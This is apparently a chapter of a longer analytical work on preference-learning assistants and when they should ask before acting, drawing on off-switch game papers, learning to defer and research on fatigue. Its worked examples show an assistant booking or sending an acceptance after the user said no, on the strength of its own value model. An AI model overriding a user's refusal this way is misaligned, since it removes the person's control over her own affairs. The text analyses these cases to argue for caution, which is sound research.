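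An assistant can be well calibrated on average and still be unreliable on the decisions that matter most. Suppose that 36 of the discerning assistant's 40 confident decisions are about trains and restaurants and four are about jobs and homes. If it gets all 36 small decisions and two of the four big ones right, it is right in 38 of 40 cases, which matches its stated confidence of 95%. An overall check would not reveal the problem with the big decisions, and a person makes so few of them that checking them separately would take decades.

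Some evidence suggests that a model's scores can help separate easy predictions from hard ones. In the heart-transplant study, the simple formula was highly accurate when it scored one option far above the other. The researchers therefore tried using the formula when the two scores differed by more than 0.1 and a language model otherwise. An assistant could use a similar gap to decide when to ask. However, a formula that leaves out something important can score the wrong option far above the right one.

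Language models can also state how sure they are. In a kidney-care study, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted the choices of synthetic patients. Its self-reported confidence averaged 75.6 after it had seen one example choice and around 79 after three or five. Higher confidence is an improvement only if accuracy rises too, and the study says calibration needs further work. Synthetic patients also make the test easier. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 of them, generated from the answers of people who had had cancer, and each answered 48 questions. A sick person would find it hard to stay attentive through that many.

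A language model's judgement of what a person prefers can depend on how the question is worded. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies when models judged what a described person would prefer, and recommends checking those judgements against real people's where possible. An assistant can easily test for inconsistency by asking the same question in different ways. If the woman's assistant predicts "accept" when asked whether she would take the job, and "stay" when asked whether she would keep the lease, it shouldn't be confident in either answer. Matching answers prove much less, because a model can consistently assign her values that she doesn't hold.

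The accuracy figures alone don't give a rate of confident errors. At 72% accuracy, that rate could range from almost nothing to 28 in every 100 decisions, depending on the model's calibration. For a product, the number to ask for is the error rate among actions the assistant took without asking, broken down by how much was at stake.

### When more data doesn't help

More data helps when a model simply lacks information, as when an assistant hasn't yet seen the woman book a hotel, but not when the data is interpreted under a wrong assumption. The two-person model of the woman, for example, grew more confident with every restaurant.

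A common method of learning from choices assumes that people choose whatever gives them most of what they want during the period they are comparing. But people also choose things for what they lead to. Someone who eats vegetables may love them, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions, even with unlimited data, the method mistakes how useful a situation is to a person for how much she enjoys being in it.

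Their simplest example has three situations: an ordinary one worth 0, a preparatory one worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. Suppose it takes 100 steps on average to get from the ordinary situation to the preparatory one. After reaching the goal, the person returns to the ordinary situation. A full round lasts about 102 steps and yields a total of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average possible.

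Now suppose the learner notices that people always go to the preparatory situation and values it at +1 instead of −1. This is its only error, and +1 is just a twentieth of the goal's value. But staying there forever now seems to earn 1 per step, while going on to the goal seems to earn only 21/102, or about 0.21. The learner therefore stays, and the person actually loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

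The woman's speed could be a means of this kind. If she settles small things quickly to keep her evenings free for her family, an assistant that treats speed as the goal will try to settle the lease tonight as well, and move her away from them. Marklund and colleagues use simple environments and leave a general theorem for later work. Their example shows that a small error can have a very large effect, but not how often that happens in real life.

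### Values and errors can look the same

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a method can't learn both people's values and their mistakes from what they do without further assumptions. This limits how much a method could be improved by assuming less about how people choose.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, represents her values by giving a number to everything she might do in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all her good sense, habits and biases. The result is her policy, π, the complete list of what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work backwards to R.

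According to the theorem, for any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person values. In a less artificial example, three explanations fit the woman's quick choices equally well and predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life. She may like quick decisions and be good at getting what she likes, she may hate quick decisions and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing and act out of habit.

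Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would behave in every possible situation, so more observations can't help. They define regret as the difference between what a person gets and the best she could have got. They show that, whatever the assistant does, some set of values fits her behaviour and makes the regret at least half as large as the largest regret that any course of action could cause.

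Choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, makes things worse here. One very short theory is that the woman values doing whatever she does. A realistic theory is longer because it has to describe both her actual goals and her biases. Any theory of her values is also about as simple as its exact opposite, because turning one into the other takes only a couple of minus signs.

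People understand each other quite well because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, so nobody seriously believes that the woman always does the opposite of what she wants. The theorem gives no reason to believe it either. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a contestant in a spelling competition who says a wrong letter, swears and looks at the floor. Everyone in the room takes his embarrassment as evidence that he wanted to spell the word correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and people use it to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. A system can use such assumptions only if somebody supplies them, so the designers of an assistant choose what counts as an error, even if they don't notice.

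### Purchases on sleepless nights

That choice matters a lot when a person's behaviour changes with her condition. Suppose the woman sleeps badly about one night in seven and shops on her phone when she does. She buys one in ten of the things she looks at on an ordinary day, but six in ten on a sleepless night, when she mostly buys equipment for hobbies she hasn't started.

One explanation is that she values these things and the quiet hours give her time to buy them. Another is that she makes mistakes when she is tired. Both predict a purchase rate of 60% on sleepless nights and 10% on other days, so each night-time purchase multiplies the odds between them by 0.6/0.6, or 1. After 12 purchases, or 1,200, the assistant's confidence in each explanation is unchanged. If its designers never included errors caused by tiredness, the assistant starts out 100% confident that she values these things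 and remains so however many purchases it sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same structure for a manipulated person. They add a two-position switch that changes only her behaviour. An observer can conclude that she is rational in both positions but wants different things in each, or that she wants the same things throughout and something has overridden her judgement in one position. Her behaviour also fits a third reading, in which the override happened to leave her pursuing what she really wants. The same readings are possible when a sleepless night, rather than a switch, changes her behaviour.

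Further evidence will look decisive only to someone who has already assumed which of her preferences count. Suppose she returns nine of the 12 purchases after a good night's sleep. Most people would conclude that the purchases were mistakes, and an assistant should probably do the same. But she may also be someone who enjoys hobbies at night and tidiness by day. Whether the assistant should serve her nighttime or daytime preferences is an ethical question, which it can't settle from her purchase history.

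### Errors that carry over

If the assistant ignores her condition and learns from all her choices together, her bad nights will affect how it treats her on good days. Suppose that over ten weeks she has 60 ordinary days and ten sleepless nights. She looks at one offer on each ordinary day and four on each sleepless night, because she is awake for longer. She buys six of the 60 daytime offers and 24 of the 40 at night, so the assistant records 30 purchases from 100 offers.

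The model estimates that she wants 30% of what she sees. This is three times her rate on ordinary days and half her rate on sleepless nights, so the estimate is wrong every day of the year. Sleepless nights are one in seven but account for 80% of her purchases. More data from the same pattern narrows the uncertainty from roughly five percentage points either way after 100 offers to half a point after 10,000, but it doesn't correct the error.

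Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they value most and sometimes slip at random. Random slips largely cancel out over many choices. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out in their account of earlier work, a method that models errors as random will mistake errors that lean the same way each time for preferences. The woman's errors at night lean towards buying. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a system can cause the behaviour it learns from, for instance if it shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that they like the product. An assistant that learned to send offers at 3 a.m., because that is when she buys, would collect more and more of this misleading evidence.

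Sleep-deprived volunteers in the Washington State experiment failed to drop an old rule, and the same failure could also introduce errors into a value model. If the woman's circumstances change and she is too tired to adjust, she might go on approving the same things as before. The assistant would then record new evidence for a preference that has just gone out of date. But those volunteers had missed more than one night's sleep, and nobody has tested whether a single bad night affects an assistant's records in this way.

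Training the assistant only on rested behaviour would keep these errors out, but it would cause others. Because she takes the 7 a.m. train when rested, the assistant will book that train for the morning after a night in a hospital corridor, when she would much rather sleep and travel at noon. Her wish to sleep is not a mistake, since ill and exhausted people often need different things. A model trained only on her good days may be confident about her bad ones simply because it has no examples that contradict it. If she then buys 24 things in ten nights, and the model doesn't account for tiredness, it may infer that her tastes have changed.

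Treatment predictors have the same gap in their evidence. People answer surveys when they are well enough to do so, but doctors would use the predictions when a patient is delirious or unconscious. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes what a person now prefers for her future illness from what she will prefer once she is ill. A model could predict the first very well and the second badly, and a calibration test on healthy people would not detect the problem.

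The assistant could instead label each piece of evidence with her likely condition and keep two estimates, 10% for ordinary days and 60% for sleepless nights. Both would then predict her well, provided the labels were right. But the assistant shouldn't dismiss everything she does when tired. The students in the Berlin experiment checked the machine more carefully at four in the morning than by day, so an assistant that discarded night-time behaviour would have lost some of their best corrections.

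## If the person is less reliable, should the system rely more on its own model?

The system should rely more on its own model for decisions where the model has a good record, such as which train to book. The woman's exhaustion alone is no reason to trust the model more about the job abroad. The argument for trusting it more has some merit, because an exhausted person can block good actions as well as miss bad ones, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong.

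### How the harm multiplies

The expected harm from a mistaken value model is the product of the chance that the model is wrong, the chance that the system acts on the mistake, the chance that nobody corrects it in time, and the loss if nobody does.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions for the woman. It is wrong about ten of them and confident enough to act on eight of those ten, and each mistake she doesn't correct costs her €500. In *Mental Fatigue*, participants corrected 73% of their own slips when fresh and 39% after two hours of work. If she corrects the assistant's mistakes at the fresh rate, her expected loss is 8 × 0.27 × €500 = €1,080. At the tired rate, it is 8 × 0.61 × €500 = €2,440, which is 2.3 times as much even though the assistant makes the same mistakes.

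Her condition may also make the model less accurate, since it learned mostly from her rested choices. If its error rate doubles as well, the assistant acts on 16 mistakes and the expected loss is €4,880, or 4.5 times the original. Weaker checking alone would add €1,360, and the doubled error rate alone would add €1,080. The remaining €1,360 comes from the combination, because she is also less likely to catch the extra mistakes.

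Expected harm can rise the most, in proportion, for people who usually check carefully. If someone normally misses 5% of mistakes but misses 39% tonight, their miss rate has risen by 34 percentage points, the same as the woman's, but their expected harm has risen almost eightfold. For someone who already misses 90%, expected harm can rise by only about 11%.

Harm does not always rise when a person is impaired. It stays at zero if the model is right, or if the assistant needs an explicit yes and she is asleep. If she can return a purchase in the morning, the loss is small however tired she was. Impairment also doesn't change the harm from background work she never checks. Some people check better when tired. With the Berlin students' error rates by day and by night, harm would fall to a seventh.

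The figure of 4.5 is therefore an inference. No experiment seems to have varied both how often a model is wrong about someone's values and how impaired that person is. The Berlin experiment comes close, but it tested a single wrong diagnosis of a machine fault.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly and inexperienced readers 79.7%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 19.8%, so the gap between the two groups grew from less than three points to almost 26.

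Weaker checking therefore did little harm when the advice was good and a lot when it was bad, as the multiplication predicts. But exhaustion differs from inexperience, because a tired expert still knows what a tumour looks like. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, another review, lists fatigue among the things that make people rely too much on automation. That is plausible, but the Berlin students did the opposite.

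### Silence counted as approval

The multiplication treats each decision separately, but an assistant also learns from what happens after it acts. If nobody objects, it may conclude that the action was welcome.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this reasoning for a robot supervised by a perfectly rational human, H, who can stop its action, a: "If H doesn't switch me off, then a must be good for H." The inference is correct for a perfectly rational person, but it becomes weaker the more mistakes the person misses.

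Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether the woman is happy for it to settle large matters alone. It settles four in one evening, and she doesn't object to any of them. It has learned from ordinary days that she misses 27% of mistakes. Suppose also that she never objects to something she wants. She is then certain to stay silent if she is happy with the arrangement, and has a 27% chance of staying silent each time if she isn't. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds that she is happy by 1/0.27, or about 3.7. After four silences the odds are 188 to 1, and the assistant is 99.5% sure.

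If she misses 61% of mistakes tonight, each silence should multiply the odds by only 1.64. Four silences would bring the odds to 7.2 to 1, or 88%. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask at 88% but go ahead at 99.5%.

Even 88% is too high if the four silences have a single cause. If her phone was in her bag all evening, the silences are no evidence of what she wants, and the assistant's estimate should still be 50%.

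This error can outlast the impairment. She recovers after a night's sleep, but the assistant is still overconfident and more likely to act without asking the following week. A designer could prevent much of this by recording whether she opened each message and ignoring her silence about messages she didn't open. Silence after opening a message is better evidence, though an exhausted person may open it and take in nothing.

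### The case for acting without her

All this seems to favour a system doing less on its own when the person is impaired, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where that would be wrong. An autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They argue that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do, and the toddler could hardly understand a problem with the driving even if there were one.

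In the game they use to formalize the argument, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which is negative if the action is bad for her. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action of value U. Asking is worth E[π(U)U], where E means the average over the robot's distribution. If the robot doesn't ask, it can act, which is worth E[U], or do nothing, which is worth 0. Δ is the value of asking minus the larger of these two values, so the robot should ask when Δ is positive.

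A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Asking her keeps every gain and avoids every loss, so Δ is never negative, however confident the robot is. If she instead decides by flipping a coin, asking her is worth half as much as acting, so it can't be better than both acting and doing nothing.

Between these extremes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational person:

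π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The noise parameter β is 0 for someone who never errs, and as it grows, her choices become more like coin flips. She makes most of her errors when little is at stake, because π(U) is close to one half when U is close to 0.

Now suppose the robot's distribution over U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard identity for normal distributions gives

E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[dπ/dU]

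Here dπ/dU is how steeply her chance of approving rises as the action gets better. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative to asking is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[dπ/dU] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she stops the action. If μ is negative, the alternative is to do nothing, and what matters is the probability that she lets the action go ahead anyway. Either way she overrides the robot's best guess. Calling that event C, for correction, gives one formula for both cases:

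Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|Pr(C)

The term σ²E[dπ/dU] is the benefit of asking, which is large when the robot is uncertain and her answers closely follow the action's real value. The term |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss from her overrides if they were random.

For example, suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and compare a person with little noise to one with a lot.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
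| Benefit of asking, σ²E[dπ/dU] | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Cost if her overrides were random, \|μ\|Pr(C) | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Δ | +0.06 | −0.27 |
| What the robot does | asks | acts without asking |

If these columns represent the woman after a good night's sleep and at hour 22, then by the formula, her assistant should ask on ordinary days and act alone tonight. Both β values are only for illustration, since nobody has measured hers at any hour. The result also depends on the assistant's confidence. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, Δ would be above +0.3 even with β = 2, and the assistant would ask.

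### Learning when she is rested, acting when she is tired

In the off-switch game, the person answers once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a series of orders, which the robot may disobey. One robot follows each order. Another estimates her values from all her orders so far, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. Her random mistakes largely cancel out in the estimate, so the second robot can serve her better than if it followed her orders.

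Milli and colleagues call the difference in value the autonomy advantage. They prove that, with a correct model, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than the obedient one. In the long run, its advantage is greatest with the least rational people, because their orders leave the most room for improvement.

A temporary impairment may end before the long-run advantage develops. Noisier orders are also poorer evidence of what a person values, and in the simulations the advantage grew more slowly when people were less rational. The woman will probably have slept before an assistant learns much from the orders she gives while exhausted.

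The most persuasive defense of autonomy is that the assistant needn't learn anything tonight, while she is exhausted, because it can rely on what it learned from years of choices she made when rested. A friend who has known her for years might do the same, and most people would be grateful to such a friend. But this argument depends on the model learned from those choices being right about tonight's decision.

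### Systems that take over from tired experts

Engineers have begun to build systems on the same principle. In a field called learning to defer, they train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to hand to a human expert. Most earlier methods assumed that the expert was equally reliable all day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who warm up briefly and then tire with each case. On one set of images, an expert's accuracy peaked at between 80% and 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%. The classifier was right 65% of the time, which was worse than an expert at their peak but better than an exhausted one. A system that tracked the expert's workload was more accurate than methods that ignored fatigue, however the cases were split between the expert and the classifier.

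*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) based part of its test on the accuracy records of three people who had labelled pictures online, one of whom got much worse towards the end. A system that adapted to this person's decline reached 93.7% accuracy in simulation, compared with 90.4% for one that assumed constant reliability. Replaying the person's 200 actual answers gave a similar gain of 3.8 points. The gains for the other two people were smaller, and in the replay one of them was too small to distinguish from chance.

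These results support letting a machine take over from a tired expert when the machine is known to be more accurate at that moment. The researchers could compare their accuracy because each picture had a correct label, but there is no such label for a person's values.

Mou and colleagues point out two dangers of their own approach. When the system takes over more cases, people oversee it less, which does harm if the model is wrong. And since the system measures the expert's accuracy only on cases it hands over, it can't detect that the expert has recovered if it rarely hands any over. The woman's assistant could go on deciding for her long after she had slept. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check whether the expert has recovered, and they want experts to be able to override the system.

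### What a confident mistake costs

In the earlier example, the assistant's estimate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If accepting the job would actually be worth −4 to the woman, the true value is five standard deviations below the mean. Under the assistant's estimate, the chance of a value that low is about three in ten million.

If the assistant acts without asking, she loses 4. If it asks her at β = 2, she approves with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, so her expected loss is 0.48. The assistant decided against asking because it calculated that asking would leave her 0.27 worse off, when asking would actually have reduced her expected loss by 3.52.

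The calculation went wrong because Δ is an average over the assistant's own distribution, which gave the true outcome almost no weight. Her exhaustion lowered the estimated value of asking, and the formula didn't include the value of asking about an error the model can't foresee.

We can instead calculate how often the model must be wrong for asking the woman to be better than acting without asking. Suppose an action is worth +1 if the model is right and −4 if it is wrong, and let q be the chance that it is wrong. Acting without asking is worth 1 − 5q on average. At β = 2, the woman allows 62% of the good actions and 12% of the bad ones, so asking her is worth about 0.62 − 1.10q. Asking is better when q exceeds 9.7%.

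Below that rate, acting is better. If the model is wrong about her trains 5% of the time, acting gains 0.75 per decision and asking gains 0.57, and she would probably prefer not to be asked about trains tonight. At 28%, roughly the error rate of the basic digital twins, acting loses 0.40 per decision, while asking gains 0.31 even though she is exhausted.

The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If the loss from a mistake is 20 instead of 4, asking is better above an error rate of about 1.9%, so an assistant that is 98% sure should still ask. The value of q should be the actual error rate on decisions of this kind, and an overconfident assistant will use a value that is much too low.

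### Refusing too much and approving too much

The noisy person at β = 2 still catches 88% of the seriously bad actions, but she blocks 38% of the good ones. This is an unusual weakness for someone who is tired, because the experiments on fatigue mostly suggest the opposite problem, that people let mistakes through.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any pattern of human error and any distribution over U. Acting and asking have the same result whenever the person approves, so they differ only when she refuses. Acting is better than asking only if

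P(good) × P(she refuses a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she refuses a bad action) × average loss

Asking can therefore lose value only when the person wrongly refuses. If she approves everything, asking is useless but no worse than acting without her, apart from the bother of another message.

Suppose the exhausted woman catches 39% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones. With the same values of +1 and −4, asking becomes better than acting at a much lower error rate than under the noisy model.

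| Person answering | Allows a good action | Allows a bad action | Asking beats acting if the model is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise, β = 0.25 | 98% | almost never | 0.45% |
| A lot of noise, β = 2 | 62% | 12% | 9.7% |
| Misses 61% of bad actions, refuses 2% of good ones | 98% | 61% | 1.3% |

The case for autonomy therefore holds only if the person refuses good actions, like the toddler with the red button, and doesn't just miss mistakes. Some impaired people may well do this, such as someone who is frightened or drunk and says no to everything. Experts can err this way too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, which means more false alarms.

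A person can also wrongly refuse an action because she lacks facts. The basic game assumes that she knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation. The woman knows how ill her relative is, but the assistant may be the only one who has read the clause about repaying moving costs. If she is about to refuse because she doesn't know about the clause, the assistant can tell her about it instead of deciding without her.

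### Values the model leaves out

Milli and colleagues also simulated a robot whose model left out something the person cares about. The autonomy advantage could then become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. The robot also disobeyed her more often than it should have. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

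A missing feature can make a sensible order look impossible. Suppose the assistant scores replies to the job offer only by how far they commit her to going. Declining scores −1, asking for another week scores 0, and accepting scores +1. The model multiplies this score by a weight for how much she wants to go. Accepting is best if the weight is positive, and declining is best if it is negative. No weight makes asking for another week the single best reply. If she tells the assistant to ask for a week, it treats the order as a slip because no weight would make her prefer that reply. Milli and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

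Her exhaustion makes this worse. On an ordinary day, an order that fits none of the values in the model is a sign that the model is incomplete. But when the assistant knows she has been awake for 22 hours, it can attribute the order to tiredness and leave the model unchanged.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from the robot's model of a person's values. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order. For each order, it finds the values that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead to the same choice. If the model is complete, they nearly always should, because a single order is easy to fit. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, a robot that used the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

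The test would expose the one-feature model after a few requests for more time, but it can't find a feature that never came up in the trial. The simulated choices varied every feature in every round, but the woman's record is mostly trains and restaurants, and none of those choices depended on living near her family. Designers should also run the test on orders from ordinary days, because an exhausted person's slips can look like evidence that the model is missing a feature.

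They also show that, if β stays the same throughout, a robot that picks the best-fitting values takes the same actions even if it uses the wrong β, because the error only scales all its estimates together. But a woman who is careful by day and erratic at night has at least two βs, and an assistant that treats all her orders as equally noisy can get her values wrong.

### Systems without doubt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should give machines an accurate sense of their own uncertainty, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one asks too often to be useful. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Excess doubt reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

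In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a robot that learns a person's tastes from her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. She makes random errors, especially between options she likes about equally. They prove that if the robot has no uncertainty about her tastes, asking such a person is never the best choice by the robot's own calculation. The result depends only on the lack of uncertainty, so it applies even when the robot is wrong about her tastes.

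They then ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Robots that kept a range of possible tastes sometimes asked, and rough methods of calculating that range worked nearly as well as more exact ones.

Asking also burdens the person, who at least has to read and answer a message. When Benavoli and colleagues account for this burden, a robot without uncertainty doesn't ask even a perfectly rational person. An assistant that considers the burden of disturbing the woman tonight, but not the chance that it is wrong about her, will send the letter without asking her.

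Their analysis assumes that the robot and the person start with the same probabilities for what her tastes might be, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

### Listening without obeying

Even a system with some doubt about what a person wants may act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the hotel's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so there is a 90% chance that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always matches her real preference, asking is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 45, or 40.5.

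The benefit of asking is therefore only half a point. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Few people answer that reliably even when fully awake. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

Neth accepts that not asking may be reasonable if Rob's starting estimate is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to make machines safe without anyone having to specify a person's values correctly. If Rob's behaviour depends on its starting estimate, somebody has to get that estimate right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

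Neth also questions whether a system will have any reason to learn what the person wants. The argument for asking assumes that the system maximises expected value and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may do better, by its own standards, to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes so much computation that real systems can at best approximate it.

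A system can listen to a person without letting her decide. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still make the choice itself, hearing the answer would never make the decision worse by Rob's own estimate. But if 2% of her answers were wrong, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

An assistant could ignore the woman in the same way. Suppose the values are again +1 and −4, and the assistant thinks it has a 2% chance of being wrong. At β = 0.25, she refuses a good action only 1.8% of the time and a bad one almost always. If she says no, the assistant's estimate of the chance of a mistake rises from 2% to 53%, and it drops the plan. At β = 2, she refuses 38% of good actions and 88% of bad ones, so the same "no" raises the estimate only to 4.5%. Acting still seems to be worth 1 − 5 × 0.045, or about 0.77, so an assistant that followed this calculation would send the acceptance after she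 had told it not to.

Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, because their models of people will be imperfect. When the person is exhausted, this is better advice for "stop" than for "go ahead". With these values, she misses a gain of 1 if the assistant obeys a mistaken "stop", perhaps only until morning if the offer stays open, but she loses 4 if it obeys a mistaken "go ahead". The assistant can reasonably use its model to question an order to accept the job, but shouldn't use it to overrule her refusal. The exception is when stopping would be dangerous, such as while driving a toddler along a motorway.

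## Can a system tell that a person is impaired?

A system can often tell that someone is probably tired, drunk or upset. It is much worse at telling whether that person is unfit to make a particular decision. When the state it looks for is rare, most of its alarms will be false. The example so far has made this too easy by telling the assistant that the woman has been awake for 22 hours, which it would normally have to infer.

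An assistant could check whether a person is impaired by asking how she feels, watching how she behaves, reading signals from her body, or giving her a short test before an important action. It can also look at what she writes, since people sometimes tell a chatbot that they are in a crisis.

### How well people know their own state

A system can easily ask a person whether they are impaired, but people can be badly impaired without feeling it. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, kept 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went three nights without any sleep.

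When people slept four or six hours a night for two weeks, their performance kept getting worse throughout. Their sleepiness ratings jumped at the start and then barely rose, and didn't reliably differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups. By the end, they performed as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. In HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose*, Van Dongen said that rested people had at most one lapse (a response slower than half a second) on a ten-minute reaction test, while people with less sleep had up to 16.

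Self-report seems to work better after a single bad night. *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* found that young adults who had lost some sleep tried harder on an attention test, did worse anyway, and knew it, like the 17 women who had been awake for about 20 hours. People may notice a change in tiredness more easily than its level. After one terrible night, the woman can compare herself with the day before, but after two weeks of short nights, being tired feels normal.

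So it is worth asking her tonight. "I'm exhausted" is good evidence, because she has little reason to make it up. "I'm fine" is weaker evidence, since she would also say it if she had been sleeping badly for weeks or just wanted to avoid the question.

An assistant with access to a sleep tracker could check her answer by adding up her extra hours awake. In *The cumulative cost*, lapses in attention rose almost linearly with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day, whether they lost the sleep all at once or over several nights. After 22 hours awake, the woman has about 6.2 extra hours. Someone who spends six hours in bed each night adds at least 2.2 a day and passes her total on the third day, probably without feeling nearly as bad.

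The sum works for averages, but individuals differ. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, a trait-like difference. Two people with the same 6.2 hours may therefore be impaired to quite different degrees. A lapse in a reaction test is also very different from misjudging a job offer.

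### Typing, blinking and the time of night

An assistant could watch for typos, slow replies, curt wording or phone use at 3 a.m. without asking the person anything, but each of these can have causes other than impairment.

Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022) point out in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* that better-studied signs of fatigue also have other causes. People blink more when they are tired, but also when their task gets easier or the road gets simpler. Their attention lapses when they are short of sleep, but also when they are bored, daydreaming or overloaded. Typing probably has the same problem. If the woman makes twice as many typos as usual, she may be exhausted, or she may be typing with one thumb while carrying a bag.

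The clock is no better on its own. Three in the morning is the middle of the working day for a night nurse.

Combining several signals should help, and Kayser and colleagues recommend it. A system could also look at the person's situation instead of the person. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarines, where a sailor has to review a stream of computer security alerts on top of other duties. Their system would estimate the crew's workload from what the boat is doing. Tracking more than 15 other vessels or making three manoeuvres in an hour would count as a high workload, and a training exercise would count as a low one. Nobody has tested these rules, and Conklin and colleagues call the link between surroundings and the quality of human review a hypothesis.

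A personal assistant already has the user's calendar and call log, so it can sensibly check them for signs that she is impaired. Six calls from a hospital in one evening and a day of cancelled meetings are a much better clue than typos because they also point to a cause. They show that she has had an awful day, but not how she is coping with it.

### Sensors in cars

Sleep loss also changes body signals. Eyelids stay closed longer, eye movements slow down, and heart rate patterns shift. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory work that estimated people's mental load with better than 90% accuracy by combining such signals. That work required eye trackers and sensors worn on the body, and it measured mental load, which isn't the same as impairment.

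This kind of detection is most advanced in cars. The European Commission's 2021 technical rules for drowsiness warnings in new cars set a modest standard, requiring a system to detect, on average, more than 40% of the episodes in which a driver is very sleepy. Those tests usually measure sleepiness by the driver's own rating on a nine-point scale, so the sensors are only as good as the self-reports that engineers check them against.

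In 2021 the US Congress went further, ordering the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to detect impaired drivers passively, without the driver having to do anything, and to prevent or limit their driving. The rule was due by November 2024, but NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gave no date for it. The agency had found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and it called the error rate of current technology around the legal limit "unacceptably high". Most cameras in today's cars are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness instead.

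By October 24 NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a critical article from a conservative outlet. CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reported that a bill to repeal the requirement was in a House committee. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving disagrees with the agency about the technology, which its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) claims "already exists today". Both sides may be partly right, because sensors that detect alcohol exist, but NHTSA needs one reliable enough to justify stopping somebody's car.

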